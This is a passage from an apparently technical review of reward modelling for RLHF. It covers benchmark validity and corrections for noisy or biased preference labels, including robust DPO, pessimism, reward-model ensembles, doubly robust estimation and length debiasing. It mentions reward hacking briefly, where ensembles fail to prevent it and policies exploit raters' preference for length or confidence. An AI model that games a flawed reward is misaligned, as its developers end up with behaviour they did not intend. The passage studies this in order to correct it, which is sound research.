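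The correlation in the last row is much higher, but five of the 13 reward models came from the same Skywork series as the stand-in. These five agreed with the stand-in unusually often and also had the five largest gains in reward, so part of the correlation reflects only that related reward models score responses similarly.

The effect of a reward model can depend heavily on the policy. InternLM2's 1.8B reward model ranked 82.8% of pairs correctly, near the middle of the 13 reward models. It produced the largest gain for OLMo, but it lowered the true reward of Llama-3.2-1B by 1.95, while each of the other 12 raised it. A GPT model preferred the damaged Llama policy's answers to the original's in only 0.9% of comparisons.

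#### Public benchmarks

In *RewardBench 2*, Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) built a harder test of accuracy from 1,865 prompts, most of them written by real users and not previously published. In most categories, a reward model must pick the one good response out of four, so guessing scores 25%. Another category uses questions with several right answers, such as naming a colour of the rainbow. It tests whether the reward model's scores differ more between right and wrong answers than among right answers, so it measures the size of score differences as well as the ranking.

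Malik and colleagues found that scores on this benchmark correlated strongly with best-of-N performance. For PPO, the scores were useful but not enough to choose a reward model. Policies could do much worse when the reward model and the policy were built on different families of language model, even if the reward model scored highly.

This difference makes sense because reinforcement learning, unlike best-of-N, depends on how far apart the scores are and changes which responses the reward model scores.

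Shang and colleagues' results are less favourable to the benchmark. They found that accuracy on its prompts, with ArmoRM supplying the preferences, correlated negatively with the trained policies' gains. Of the 13 reward models, the one with the highest official score ranked between tenth and twelfth for all four policies. ArmoRM's particular preferences may explain some of this, since that reward model agreed with them on only 79.6% of the training pairs.

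*Personalized RewardBench* (2026) tests how well reward models judge responses for individual users. The rank correlation between its scores and later performance was 0.26 for best-of-N and 0.37 for PPO. The correlations for two other personalised benchmarks were only 0.03 to 0.14. Scores on Personalized RewardBench predicted performance slightly better for PPO than for best-of-N, so the opposite pattern in Malik and colleagues' results may not be general.

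#### Where accuracy is still informative

Very low accuracy reliably indicates that a proxy will be a poor target for optimisation. Gao and colleagues found that proxies trained on fewer than 2,000 comparisons predicted the labels barely better than chance, and that optimising against them achieved little. They also found weak evidence that proxies of the same design, trained on the same kind of labels, were equally robust to optimisation if they had equal loss on held-out comparisons, regardless of the combination of model size and amount of data.

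Shang and colleagues tested accuracy as a predictor of policy gains under harder conditions. Their 13 reward models came from different developers, and all had accuracies in a narrow range, between 77.8% and 86.4%. Differences in training data, score variance and fit with the policy can easily outweigh a few points of accuracy. The least accurate model produced the second-largest gain for two of the four policies.

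A developer can therefore use accuracy to discard bad reward models, but should choose among the rest by trying them on the policy. If the developer has to rely on accuracy, the results support measuring it on the prompts that the policy will train on.

With human labels there is also the problem described earlier, that a reward model can raise its accuracy by copying the raters' shared biases.

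## Methods that correct for errors in the learned reward

Developers who cannot find a better reward model can still change how they fit the reward, how they use its scores, or what data they collect. The best choice depends on the source of the error, and most corrections address only one kind of error.

### Flipped labels

Random label flips shrink the learned gaps, and more data of the same kind does not restore them. Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, correct for the flips in the loss. Let u be the learned gap in favour of the answer labelled as chosen, ℓ(u) = −log σ(u) the ordinary loss, and ε the flip rate, which must be below 50%. The corrected loss is

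[(1 − ε)·ℓ(u) − ε·ℓ(−u)]/(1 − 2ε),

where ℓ(−u) is the loss the pair would have if its label were reversed.

To see that this is unbiased, let u be the gap in favour of the answer that the rater actually picked. The label is intact with probability 1 − ε and reversed with probability ε, so the corrected loss averages

{(1 − ε)·[(1 − ε)·ℓ(u) − ε·ℓ(−u)] + ε·[(1 − ε)·ℓ(−u) − ε·ℓ(u)]}/(1 − 2ε).

The terms in ℓ(−u) cancel, leaving ℓ(u)·[(1 − ε)² − ε²]/(1 − 2ε), which equals ℓ(u), the loss on the unflipped label. The proof holds for any loss, so the correction applies to DPO as well as to reward models.

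For the logistic loss, ℓ(−u) = ℓ(u) + u, and the corrected loss simplifies to

ℓ(u) − ε·u/(1 − 2ε).

When ε is 10%, the correction therefore subtracts 0.125 from the loss for each unit the gap widens in the labelled direction. As the gap grows, the ordinary loss levels off at zero, but the corrected loss keeps falling without limit. With one vote per pair, a flexible reward model can lower the corrected loss indefinitely by widening every gap, including those with flipped labels, so developers have to bound the scores or stop training early.

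Another way to use a known ε is to include the label flips in the choice probability and minimise −log[(1 − ε)·σ(u) + ε·σ(−u)]. Chowdhury and colleagues object that this is not an unbiased estimate of the clean loss, but with unlimited data its minimum is still at the true gap, and it is bounded below.

Some practitioners had already used a "conservative" loss, (1 − ε)·ℓ(u) + ε·ℓ(−u). It prevents extreme reward gaps but, on average, moves the fitted gap further from the true one. When 10% of the labels are flipped and the true gap is 2, the ordinary loss gives a fitted gap of 1.42 and the conservative loss gives 1.07.

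#### What a wrong flip rate does

The proof requires the correct ε, which developers rarely know. Chowdhury and colleagues tune it by cross-validation. If the actual rate is 10%, the corrected fit with unlimited votes gives these gaps:

| Assumed flip rate | Fitted gap when the true gap is 1 | Fitted gap when the true gap is 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.78 | 1.42 |
| 5% | 0.87 | 1.65 |
| 10% | 1.00 | 2.00 |
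| 15% | 1.18 | 2.67 |
| 20% | 1.44 | infinite |

Overestimating the rate of flipped labels does more damage than underestimating it. When the true reward gap between two answers is 2, the worse answer gets 19.5% of the labels. If the developer expects flips alone to give it 20%, no finite reward gap is large enough to fit the labels.

The correction also makes the loss noisier. Its values for an intact and a reversed label differ by u/(1 − 2ε), so the flips give it a variance of

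ε(1 − ε)·u²/(1 − 2ε)².

For a reward gap of 2, flipped labels add a variance of 0.56 to the corrected loss at a flip rate ε of 10%, 1.8 at 20% and 24 at 40%. In Chowdhury and colleagues' bounds, the number of comparisons needed grows by a factor of 1/(1 − 2ε)², which is 1.6, 2.8 and 25 at those rates. They point out that dropping the division by 1 − 2ε keeps the variance bounded without moving the minimum, but it also shrinks the useful part of the loss, so just as many comparisons are needed.

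#### Tests of the corrected loss

Chowdhury and colleagues trained GPT-2 Large to write positive film reviews and used a sentiment classifier's score as the true reward. They kept only pairs whose rewards differed by more than 0.1, then reversed 40% of the labels.

| Loss | Reward after DPO training | Reward after training a reward model and then PPO |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary loss, clean labels | 0.99 | 0.99 |
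| Ordinary loss, flipped labels | 0.88 | 0.78 |
| Conservative loss, flipped labels | 0.83 | 0.87 |
| Corrected loss, flipped labels | 0.99 | 0.94 |

The test suits the correction because the researchers flipped the labels themselves, at a uniform rate. On HH-RLHF, they assumed a flip rate of 10%, and the corrected loss raised Llama-2-7B's win rate over the starting model's by 51%, compared with 46% for ordinary DPO and 39% for the conservative loss.

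*CompassDPO* (2026), which proposes a rival method, reversed up to 30% of the labels in a safety dataset. Performance declined more slowly with the corrected loss but still dropped noticeably at higher flip rates. The growing variance may explain some of this drop, because each training step uses only a small batch of labels.

The correction also assumes that a label is equally likely to flip whichever answer the rater picked. If B's friendlier tone lowers A's share of the labels to 45%, applying the correction with a 10% flip rate widens B's lead in learned reward from 0.20 to 0.25.

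### Pessimism

A developer can address estimation error by discounting scores that rest on few comparisons. Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023), in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, do this for a reward that is linear in known features, r(x, y) = θ·φ(x, y). They fit θ̂ in the usual way, then take all values of θ close enough to θ̂ to be plausible given the data. For each policy, they compute the lowest average reward across these values, and they choose the policy for which it is highest.

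Write φ_π for the average features of a policy's responses and Σ for the average of ddᵀ over the comparisons, where d is the difference in features between the two answers. The lower bound is

θ̂·(φ_π − v) − f·√[(φ_π − v)ᵀ(Σ + λI)⁻¹(φ_π − v)].

The radius f shrinks roughly like √(d₀/n) for d₀ parameters and n comparisons, and λ is a small constant. The square root is large when the policy's responses have features that rarely differed between compared answers.

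The reference point v is necessary because comparisons only measure differences in reward. Suppose answer A has features (1, 1) and answer B has features (1, 0). Comparing them gives no information about the weight of the first feature, because both have the same value for it. With v = 0 and a very small λ, both answers therefore get very large penalties. If v is set to B's features, the penalties reflect only the uncertainty about the difference in reward between A and B. Zhu and colleagues suggest using the most common feature vector in the data as v.

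Maximizing the plain reward estimate can provably fail where pessimism succeeds. In one problem with four possible answers, always giving the answer with the highest fitted reward has an expected regret of at least 0.1 for every n above 1. With probability 1 − δ, the pessimistic policy's regret is at most a constant times log(1/δ)/√n.

A simpler, invented example shows how more data can fail to help. Response A is one unit better than B, and C is exactly as good as B. Raters compare A with B in all but one of the n comparisons, and the last compares C with B. Half the time, the single rater picks C, and the plain fit then gives C the highest score the developer permits. The policy then chooses C and loses one unit, so its expected regret stays near 0.5 however large n is. Choosing the response with the highest 95% lower bound on its lead over B avoids this. With 400 votes between A and B,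 the bound for A is about 0.8, while the bound for C after one vote in its favor is about −2.9.

No method can improve on the pessimistic method by more than a constant factor in the worst case, provided the comparisons cover the best policy's features well. The guarantee is still hard to use directly. If rewards can be as large as 5, the radius f contains a factor of about 150, which makes the intervals very wide. The formula also does not apply to a reward model whose features change during training.

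Zhu and colleagues regard InstructGPT's KL penalty as an approximation to pessimism because it keeps the policy near familiar responses. But the penalty depends only on how the policy differs from π₀, not on how often raters have compared a response.

With a correct prior, shrinkage to the posterior mean gives the highest average reward, and pessimism may give less. When developers have no prior they trust, a lower bound protects against bad outcomes, but only those that come from having too few comparisons. If raters share a bias, the interval narrows around the biased reward as votes accumulate.

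### Ensembles of reward models

For large reward models, developers approximate the uncertainty by training several models and measuring how much their scores differ. Developers may then use the average score, the lowest score, or the average minus a multiple of the variance. *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* (2026) derives all three from one formula.

Let p be the distribution of a response's reward across the ensemble. Suppose an adversary can replace p with a less favourable distribution Q, at a cost of β times the KL divergence of Q from p. The lowest value the adversary can reach is the minimum over Q of E_Q[r] + β·KL(Q ‖ p). The minimising Q is proportional to p(r)·exp(−r/β), by the same algebra that gave the best policy under the KL penalty, and the minimum is

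−β·log E_p[exp(−r/β)].

As β grows, this approaches the average score. As β approaches zero, it approaches the lowest score. If p is normal with mean μ and variance σ², it is exactly μ − σ²/(2β).

Suppose eight of ten reward models give a response 3 and the other two give it −1. The average is 2.2.

| β | Exact formula | Average minus variance/(2β) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.06 | 2.06 |
| 1 | 0.54 | 0.78 |
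| 0.1 | −0.84 | −12.0 |

At β = 0.1, the variance rule gives a value far below the lowest score in the ensemble. The paper still recommends it as the default for small ensembles because the exact formula is sensitive to a single low score. But the variance is also hard to estimate from a few models, and with five, the estimate has a relative error of about 71%.

The paper presents 1/(2β) as a principled multiple for the variance, which leaves developers one fewer setting to tune. But the derivation gives this value only if the adversary's β equals the β of the policy's KL penalty, and the paper says the two can differ. It also derives an optimistic counterpart, which adds σ²/(2β) instead of subtracting it. A developer who believes p and wants the highest expected value of the penalised objective should use neither adjustment, because that objective is linear in the reward and its expected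 value depends only on μ. The paper reports no experiments.

*Helping or Herding?* (2023) tested ensembles of reward models on human preference data. In some ensembles the members differed only in their fine-tuning, and in others they also differed in their pretraining. Both kinds failed to prevent several real cases of reward hacking. According to *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, the same study found that taking the lowest score can do worse than averaging when the ensemble is small or its members are strongly correlated.

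Ensembles can use less computation by sharing most of their parameters, but this leaves fewer ways for the models' reward estimates to differ. *UMM-RM* (2025) describes some with one shared network and several output layers, and others with small trainable additions to a fixed network. An earlier comparison found the latter more effective against reward hacking.

Even fully separate models learn the same bias if they learn from the same votes. Suppose A is the better answer, but five reward models all score B between 0.15 and 0.25 units higher. Their variance is tiny, so the variance penalty hardly changes the scores.

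### Doubly robust estimation

Modelling error remains even with unlimited comparisons, so confidence intervals do not remove it. In *Doubly Robust Alignment for Large Language Models*, Xu, Ye and colleagues (2025) estimate how often raters would choose the trained policy's response over the reference policy's, and train the policy to raise this win rate instead of relying on a single reward function. If choices follow the Bradley–Terry formula and there is no KL penalty, the policy with the highest win rate also has the highest average reward.

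The data for each prompt are two responses, Y₁ and Y₂, drawn from π₀, and a label Z, which is 1 if the rater chose Y₁ and 0 otherwise. There are two simple ways to estimate the win rate of a policy π:

- Fit a preference model ĝ(y, y′), which predicts the probability that raters choose y over y′. Then draw responses y from π and average the predictions ½[ĝ(y, Y₁) + ĝ(y, Y₂)]. This direct estimate is wrong if ĝ is wrong.
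- Use the actual labels, but give each response the weight ŵ(y) = π(y)/π̂₀(y), so that responses π favours count more. The estimate is the average of ½[ŵ(Y₁)·Z + ŵ(Y₂)·(1 − Z)]. It needs no preference model, but it is wrong if π̂₀ misstates the probabilities with which the responses were drawn.

The doubly robust estimator starts from the direct estimate and uses the weights to correct its mistakes on the observed labels. It averages

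½·E_π[ĝ(y, Y₁) + ĝ(y, Y₂)] + ½·[ŵ(Y₁) − ŵ(Y₂)]·[Z − ĝ(Y₁, Y₂)].

To find its bias, let g be the raters' actual choice probability, d = ĝ − g the preference model's error, and w = π/π₀ the correct weight. The first term is too high on average by E_π[d(y, Y₂)], which equals E[w(Y₁)·d(Y₁, Y₂)] when both responses come from π₀. In the second term, Z − ĝ averages −d. Swapping the two responses reverses the sign of d, so the two weights contribute equally, and the term averages −E[ŵ(Y₁)·d(Y₁, Y₂)]. The total bias is

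E[(w(Y₁) − ŵ(Y₁))·d(Y₁, Y₂)].

Every term is a product of the two errors, so the bias disappears if either the weights or the preference model is right.

In the jumper question, suppose π₀ gives A and B equally often, raters choose A over B 73% of the time, and π always gives A. The win rate of π against π₀ is then 0.616, counting a tie as half a win. In the table, the wrong preference model gives A and B equal chances of being preferred, and the wrong reference policy gives A 80% of the time.

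| Preference model | Reference policy | Direct | Weighted labels | Doubly robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Right | 0.500 | 0.616 | 0.616 |
| Right | Wrong | 0.616 | 0.385 | 0.616 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 0.500 | 0.385 | 0.572 |

Developers who drew the compared responses from their own model know π₀ exactly, so in principle they can tolerate any error in ĝ. But the estimate becomes very noisy when π moves far from π₀, because the average of w² under π₀ is the coverage coefficient C(π). Xu and colleagues assume bounded weights in their theory and clip large weights in practice, and the clipping reintroduces some bias.

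The estimator was tested on film reviews written by a small language model, with labels from a sentiment classifier. The trained policy's actual win rate was 0.681. The wrong preference model gave random numbers as predictions, and the wrong reference policy was the language model before fine-tuning. Over 500 simulations, the estimator's error barely fell beyond 800 comparisons when both were wrong. The error was much smaller when either was right, and close to zero with 1,500 comparisons when both were right.

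Xu and colleagues also trained policies with the estimator and had GPT-4o-mini judge the results. On summaries, their policies clearly beat both DPO and PPO. On dialogue, the version that used a Bradley–Terry model did about as well as DPO. It won 57% of comparisons with PPO, although both used the same reward model. A version with a more general preference model did best. The experiments used only fairly small language models.

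The method's estimate converges to the rate at which raters would choose the policy's responses, even if the model of the raters is wrong. That rate includes choices raters make because of tone, so the method does not correct for the raters' own errors.

### Variance reduction under a wrong model

Ye, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback for Large Language Models Fine-Tuning*, keep the ordinary reward model and add a more flexible preference model to help fit it. Their loss has three parts:

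(loss on the observed labels) − (predicted loss on the same pairs) + (predicted loss on fresh pairs).

The flexible model predicts the labels for the last two parts. The reference policy supplies the fresh pairs, which need no human labels. If the reference policy is right, the last two parts have the same average, so they cancel.

Suppose raters prefer accurate friendly answers to plain ones 88% of the time and inaccurate friendly answers to plain ones 27% of the time, but the reward model cannot tell accurate answers from inaccurate ones. If half of π₀'s friendly answers are accurate, the fitted model gives every friendly answer a reward 0.30 higher than a plain one, as in the example of wool and cotton. In a small dataset where 60% happen to be accurate, the difference would be 0.56. Applying a flexible model that distinguishes accurate from inaccurate answers to many new answers from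 π₀ corrects for the unrepresentative sample, moving the estimate back towards 0.30.

But 0.30 is still wrong for both kinds of friendly answer. The method makes the estimate more stable around the closest fit, r_m, without moving r_m towards the raters' actual choices. It therefore reduces the estimation error that modelling error makes worse, but not the modelling error itself. If the reward model can represent the choices exactly, an unlucky mix of pairs does not pull the fit away from the truth. This is why Ye and colleagues find no gain in that case once there is plenty of data.

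On HH-RLHF, the policy's responses were preferred to those of nine other methods 53% to 98% of the time, depending on the method. A rate of 53% is close to an even split.

### Why reweighting cannot remove judgement error

All the methods so far take the raters' choices, perhaps with random flips, as the target. When the choices themselves are biased, a natural idea is to give the suspect comparisons less weight. In the jumper example, raters pick A 55% of the time. If a vote for A has weight w_A and a vote for B has weight w_B, the fitted gap is

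log(0.55·w_A/(0.45·w_B)) = 0.20 + log(w_A/w_B).

Reweighting a whole pair scales the weights on votes for A and votes for B equally, so the pair's estimated gap doesn't change. When a reward model pools many pairs, such weights do change the fit, but only by choosing a different compromise among biased choices. To recover the true gap of 1.0, votes for A need 2.2 times the weight of votes for B. But as in the earlier example, the same votes could come from raters biased in A's favour when A is one unit worse than B, and votes for A would then need only 0.30 times the weight of votes for B. Choosing the right weights therefore requires knowing the bias first.

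This limit applies to any method that uses only the comparisons. Because the data have the same distribution in both cases, the method gives A with the same average probability q in both cases. Its expected regret is 1 − q if A is better and q if B is better. These add up to 1, so the expected regret is at least 0.5 in one of the two cases, however many comparisons the developer collects.

### Adding ratings

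A rating shows how much better one response is, which a single choice does not. Viano, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Direct Preference Optimization with Rating Information*, propose two main ways to use ratings. One subtracts a multiple of the rating gap from DPO's implied reward gap inside the loss. The other adds a penalty to the loss. With u for the learned gap and s for the difference between the two ratings, it minimises

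−log σ(u) + (s − u)²/(2V),

where V is the assumed variance of the rating differences. This second method also works when only some pairs have ratings.

Ratings help most with large reward gaps, where nearly everyone makes the same choice. At a true gap of 4, 100 votes estimate the gap with a standard error of about 0.75. The mean of 100 rating differences with a standard deviation of 1 would have a standard error of 0.1. In Viano and colleagues' bounds, the number of comparisons that DPO needs grows exponentially with the range of the rewards, while accurate ratings make the growth polynomial. The second method's theory assumes that rating differences are already in reward units, but a point on a ten-point scale may not equal one unit of log-odds.

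Viano and colleagues trained three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters using GPT-4's ratings. On two benchmarks judged by another language model, their first method ranked first in three of six tests and second or third in the rest. They then swapped the ratings of the chosen and rejected responses in up to 30% of the data. Performance fell quickly when the method weighted the ratings heavily but barely changed when it weighted them less.

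These gains are reductions in estimation error, because the analysis defines the "true" reward as the one that generates the annotator's choices. An annotator who overvalues friendliness will probably also give friendly answers higher ratings. Ratings can reduce judgement error only if they contain information that the choices lack, such as how the advice turned out.

Combining biased votes with accurate ratings does not remove the bias. Suppose the ratings correctly put A one unit ahead, but only 55% of votes favour it. The combined loss gives an estimated gap of 0.85 with V = 1 and 0.43 with V = 10. Collecting more of both kinds of data does not change these values.

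### Expert checks on a sample

Experts who test the code or know which soak shrinks wool can supply the missing information, but they can examine only a small share of responses. To estimate an average, developers can score everything with the proxy and use the experts to measure the proxy's average error:

corrected average = (average proxy reward of all responses) − (average of r̂ − r* on the checked ones).

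Suppose a new version of a model scores 0.30 higher than the old one on the proxy, averaged over 10,000 prompts. Experts grade both versions' responses on 200 of those prompts, chosen at random, and find that the proxy overstated the gain by 0.25 on average, with a standard deviation of 1. The corrected gain is 0.05, with a standard error of about 0.07. If true gains have a standard deviation of 2 across prompts, an estimate from the experts' grades alone would have a standard error of 0.14.

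The correction is unbiased if the sample is random, the experts grade in reward units, and their errors average zero. This holds however biased the proxy is, although a worse proxy requires more checks.

However, this corrects an average without showing which responses the proxy misjudges. To correct the scores used in training, developers must generalise from the checked responses, for example by relating the proxy's errors to a few features such as length and tone. This leaves errors that depend on other features. Checks on π₀'s responses would also probably miss a rare response that training later makes common, so developers have to repeat the checks as the policy changes.

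### Removing the effect of length or style

If developers know which feature biases raters, they can try to remove its effect. One procedure adds a separate length term to the choice formula,

log-odds of choosing y over y′ = r(y) − r(y′) + b·(length of y − length of y′),

fits r and b together, and discards b when scoring responses. For this to work, r must not be able to represent length itself. A language model that reads the whole answer can, so the split between r and b is arbitrary unless developers restrict r.

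Even a perfect split removes too much if length has real value. Suppose a hundred extra words add useful detail worth 0.15 units on average, and raters overvalue them by 0.10. The comparisons show only the total effect, 0.25. Removing all of it changes the error from +0.10 to −0.15 per hundred words, which makes the reward less accurate. Complete removal helps only when the bias is more than half of the total effect.

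Developers could measure the 0.10 with a controlled edit like the earlier one for tone, but one that adds only padding. They could then subtract that amount and keep the rest. This assumes that raters overvalue useful and useless words equally.

Once length no longer raises the reward, a policy can also exploit related features. If raters also overvalue a confident tone, and longer answers tend to be more confident, removing the length effect still leaves a reward for confidence. Developers need a separate edit test for tone, with length held fixed.
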